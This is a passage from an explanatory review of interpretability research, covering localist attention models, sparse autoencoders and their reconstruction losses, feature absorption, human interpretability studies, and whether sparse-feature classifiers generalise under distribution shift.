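N · e^(−δ/τ).

With 100 positions, δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.00002%. At τ = 1, the formula gives more than 1, so it sets no limit. The theorem also shows that a strong enough penalty will set the weights between blocks to zero.

The result assumes that the right block already has a clear lead. If it does, concentrated attention follows almost immediately from the attention formula. The theorem does not show that training on real text will produce such a lead. It is also unclear how the penalty applies to a standard transformer, which uses the same attention weights at every position and so has no separate weights for each block.

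A later version, *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025), lets the model add blocks when the expected benefit exceeds a set penalty. The paper proves that this process eventually stops, but not that the resulting blocks match concepts people would recognise.

The experiments are in *AILA* (Diederich, 2025). The model had two layers and about 23 million weights, and was trained on 2.1 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each block was five consecutive words. The table gives the spread of attention as the number of equally attended positions that would have the same entropy.

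| Locality setting | Positions attended to | Perplexity | Accuracy for the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (localist) | 41 | 8.51 | 79.4% |
| 0.8 | 129 | 9.81 | 76.6% |
| 0.6 | 141 | 4.65 | 84.7% |
| 0.4 | 144 | 4.67 | 84.9% |
| 0 (distributed) | 145 | 4.66 | 84.1% |

Only the fully localist setting concentrated attention substantially, and it nearly doubled the perplexity. Diederich recommends a setting of 0.6 as combining interpretability with the best performance, but at that setting attention was almost as widely spread as in the distributed model, and perplexity was practically the same.

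The absolute scores are also hard to believe. A perplexity below 5 and an accuracy of about 85% would be extraordinary for such a small model with so little training data. The model may have had access to the words it was supposed to predict, in which case even the comparison between settings would be unreliable. The theory allows the dial to be changed without retraining, but Diederich trained a separate model for each setting in the table. He recommends repeating the experiments with 100 to 300 million weights, still far fewer than in current large language models.

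## Can a trained network be explained through selective features without loss?

Building a network from selective parts can reduce its accuracy or require a great deal of computing power. Researchers can avoid both problems by leaving the network as it is and looking for selective features in its activations. The network's accuracy then stays the same, but the explanation may omit or distort part of what the network does.

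### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers record a layer's activations, h, on a large amount of text or many images. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild these activations in two steps:

z = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz

The first step, the encoder, computes a list z with one activation for each feature. D is the dictionary, which gives each feature a direction in the layer. The second step adds up these directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, to produce the reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

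loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving every feature activation and doubling every direction.

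Because of superposition, the dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a layer of 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. About 114 of the features were active at a time.

The penalty also distorts the reconstruction. If a single feature is present with strength x, the autoencoder minimises (x − z)² + λz, where z is the reconstructed strength. The minimum is at z = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.1 comes out as 0. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations.

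### Measuring the loss

To measure how much an explanation leaves out, researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the later layers as usual, and record how much worse the network's predictions become. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, lost 10% to 40% of its performance.

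Explaining a whole model means replacing many layers, and the errors can build up. Barez and colleagues discuss a test of cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the outputs of a transformer's layers of units, including later ones. When researchers replaced all these layers in an 18-layer transformer, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about 50% of the test texts. The replacement can match the original exactly on a given text, but only if researchers copy the original's attention patterns and normalisation and add back the errors, which are the part of the computation that the features do not explain.

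Larger dictionaries seem to reduce the errors, but training them takes a lot of compute. A full set of transcoders needs a separate dictionary for each pairing of a layer with itself or a later layer, which comes to 903 for a model with 42 layers. Training a set for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours of H100 processing time.

Sharkey and colleagues report that what a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct is structured rather than just noise. Massive activations may contribute to this error. If an autoencoder misses every activation by the same percentage, an activation 10,000 times the median adds 100 million times as much squared error as the median one. Training may therefore focus on reconstructing a few numbers that barely change from one input to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines this problem.

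### Features that absorb others, split or change between runs

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the dictionary contains the network's own features. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that the layer represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features would rebuild the activations with a penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between the two directions would rebuild them just as well with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, and anyone who uses the general "starts with S" feature to find such words will miss *short*.

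The same arithmetic applies to combinations of properties. A dictionary could describe ten colours and ten shapes with 20 features, two active for each object, or with 100 features for the combinations, only one active. The penalty is lower with the 100 features. But these features resemble the pair code in the earlier example, where a readout that learned colours from squares failed on circles. A larger dictionary can therefore be sparser but less useful for generalising to new combinations.

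Features can also split as the dictionary grows. A feature for the word "bank" may become one for investment banks and one for river banks, which makes each easier to interpret. In less helpful cases, a feature splits into detectors for particular words.

Dictionaries also differ between runs. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Common and clear features tend to recur more often than rare ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

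Some evidence suggests that dictionaries capture something real. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) argue that two networks can represent the same features but mix them differently across their units. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and the closest unit in the other mixes that feature equally with two others, the two units correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the feature.

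Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different seeds on 64 known features and compared the two networks in each pair, first by their units and then by their sparse autoencoder features. For networks with 16 or 32 units, the autoencoder features matched much better than the units did. For networks with 8 units they matched less well, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common. Matching also improved in the deep layers of image networks. This is compatible with unstable dictionaries, since the average match can improve even if many features have no counterpart in the other network.

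### What people find easier to understand

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people understand dictionary features better than units. They recruited 481 participants for three online experiments, and 392 met the requirements. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or feature and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine.

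The researchers built the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like a sparse autoencoder, approximates activations as sums of a few directions, but allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most, learned ten features from them, and tested the feature that was most often the strongest. These features influenced the network's output at least as much as the units did.

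In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly by noticing that all nine images showed the same kind of object, such as monkeys. In the other two experiments, the researchers matched the kinds of object in the two sets of images as closely as they could.

| Experiment | Correct answers, units | Correct answers, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, objects not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
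| ResNet50, objects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, objects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. If participants recognised the pattern in some trials and guessed in the rest, the scores for ResNet50 with matched objects mean they recognised it in about 52% of trials for units and 70% for features. For VGG16, the shares were 54% and 63%.

The two networks were about equally easy to understand through their units, but ResNet50 was easier to understand through its features, even though these were spread over more units. ResNet50 is also more accurate, so greater accuracy and more mixing within units did not make this network harder to understand when the researchers looked at directions. The comparison covers only two networks, so it does not establish a trend.

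Apart from the contrasting set, participants saw only images that activated a unit or feature very strongly, so the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues studied would have scored well on this test. Recognising a pattern in the images is also easier than predicting what the network will do. Studies with people are also slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants described features of an image model and predicted where those features would respond, and they took 25 minutes on average for just two features.

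*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet's units with its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. A fairly small number of components accounted for much of the variation and strongly affected the network's output. In a user study, the most important components were significantly easier to interpret than the most important units.

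Units are still more selective than random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet reduced the number of distinct concepts with their own detector by 80%. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing a random direction did less damage to particular classes than removing a unit. Training aligns some information with units, but carefully chosen directions are easier to understand than units.

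### Do sparse features generalise better?

A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, so it should perform better under distribution shift than a classifier that uses all of a layer's activations. Two groups tested this on language models in 2025.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose average activations differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that used the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

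When a selection procedure used validation data to choose the best method for each task, adding the sparse classifiers to the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. The classifiers also did not help on average when training data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

The last result contrasts with the gains that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found for image classifiers trained on wrong labels. The results may differ partly because Kantamneni and colleagues gave their ordinary classifier a tuned penalty on large weights, which can also protect against wrong labels.

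On eight tasks with shifted test data, the sparse classifiers often did worse than the ordinary one. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the test examples. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it was highly selective for the English words rather than the concept.

The researchers also asked a language model to rank the features by relevance and removed those that seemed irrelevant. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it, so accidental patterns were not the main cause of the drop.

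Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. Their shifted test used different collections of requests and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

A linear classifier on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data. No single dictionary feature was enough to fit even the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 features did almost perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but noticeably worse on the shifted data.

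Smith and colleagues also trained classifiers on the full reconstruction to test whether the autoencoder had discarded useful information. Using the reconstruction lowered AUC by 0.0018 on new examples from the same distribution, but by 0.048 on shifted data, about 27 times as much. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations reduced the drop on shifted data only to 0.039. An explanation can therefore seem almost complete on ordinary test data but lack information available to the network on unfamiliar inputs.

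Sparse features were more useful for finding faults in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this fault before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the ordinary classifier too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with sparse features, but they could also find them with an ordinary classifier.

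Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that these experiments do not test whether a dictionary describes a network well. Even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier that used only a few features might generalise no better. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. That is close to asking whether selective representations generalise better, and for these tasks the answer was mostly no.

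Marks thinks a fairer test is to have people decide which features a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had earlier done this with a classifier trained on biographies, removing features related to gender without data labelled for gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear classifiers on raw activations, too, can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In superposition, a direction that picks up one concept may also pick up others. A classifier can compensate by relying on which concepts occurred together in training, but it can then make errors when they occur in a new combination. Sparse autoencoders also failed this test. The paper recommends sparse coding, which searches for the best few features for each input separately instead of estimating them all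 in one step with an encoder.

### Simple features take up more room

Reconstruction error and principal components both measure importance by variation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading. It discusses a small network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complex nonlinear one. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variation and the complex one for only about 5%.

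The first few principal components therefore separated inputs clearly by the simple property and hardly at all by the complex one. Single units had the same bias. Even those that carried information about the complex property usually responded more to the simple one. A sparse autoencoder could also miss the complex property. If it captured everything else, it would still account for about 95% of the variation, but the network would do no better than chance on half of its answers.

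One reason for the bias is that networks usually learn simple properties first. When the researchers trained the network on the complex property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear property such as XOR in several ways, so the variation due to it can spread over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

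### Explanations that can fail a test

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong, to include controls and measurements, and to test with human subjects whether explanations help.

One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. Other researchers had found that replacing the network's weights with random ones left many of these maps looking almost the same. Such maps often highlight edges, which look meaningful to people whether or not the network uses them.

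*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia language models with sparse autoencoders for versions with random weights. In many settings, the two had similar reconstruction errors and similar scores for how well a short description fitted each feature. A random network still responds differently to different words, which may be enough to produce features that are easy to describe. A high score is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

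This is an objection to common ways of scoring dictionaries, and stricter tests are available. Barez and colleagues recommend three: removing a feature should remove its concept from the network's responses, activating the feature alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and the feature should affect only that concept. The experiments with classifiers are also falsifiable tests, and their results led Smith and colleagues to announce that they would give lower priority to fundamental work on sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader change of direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now favours work that it can test on concrete tasks related to safety over trying to understand models completely.

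### Do networks consist of single-meaning features?

A deeper objection is that a complete dictionary of selective features may not exist. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. A lot of evidence supports the weak hypothesis, including the sentiment neuron. But a long enough list of features would explain a whole network only if the strong hypothesis were true and every direction had a single meaning that people could understand.

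There are several reasons to doubt that selective features can explain a trained network without loss. It is often unclear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one feature or a group of features for different breeds, and larger dictionaries keep producing finer divisions. A direction in activation space may also hold an intermediate result, such as a running total, that matters to the computation but matches nothing recognisable in the input. The examples that activate it most would then seem unrelated, despite its clear function.

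Networks may also contain knowledge that they do not represent explicitly. A language model can write "big red bus" rather than "red big bus" without having a feature for the adjective-order rule, if many weights together make the usual order more likely. *Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how much a computation can differ from its visible representation. This method lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the values it handles look meaningless even though the computation is orderly.

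Marks and others reply that sparse autoencoders can be useful without revealing a network's true features. They compare sparse autoencoders to clustering, whose groups may suggest an explanation but need not be the only correct ones. Marks also argues that if interpretability is ever to be useful, approximate explanations should already be of some use. On this view, the features an autoencoder learns suggest hypotheses, and researchers still have to test each one on the network itself.

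Another response is to change the network to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model so that its activations become sparse combinations of dictionary features, while largely preserving its performance. One version trains the model and the autoencoder together and keeps the features' directions close to perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but it loses the original advantage of leaving the network, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.
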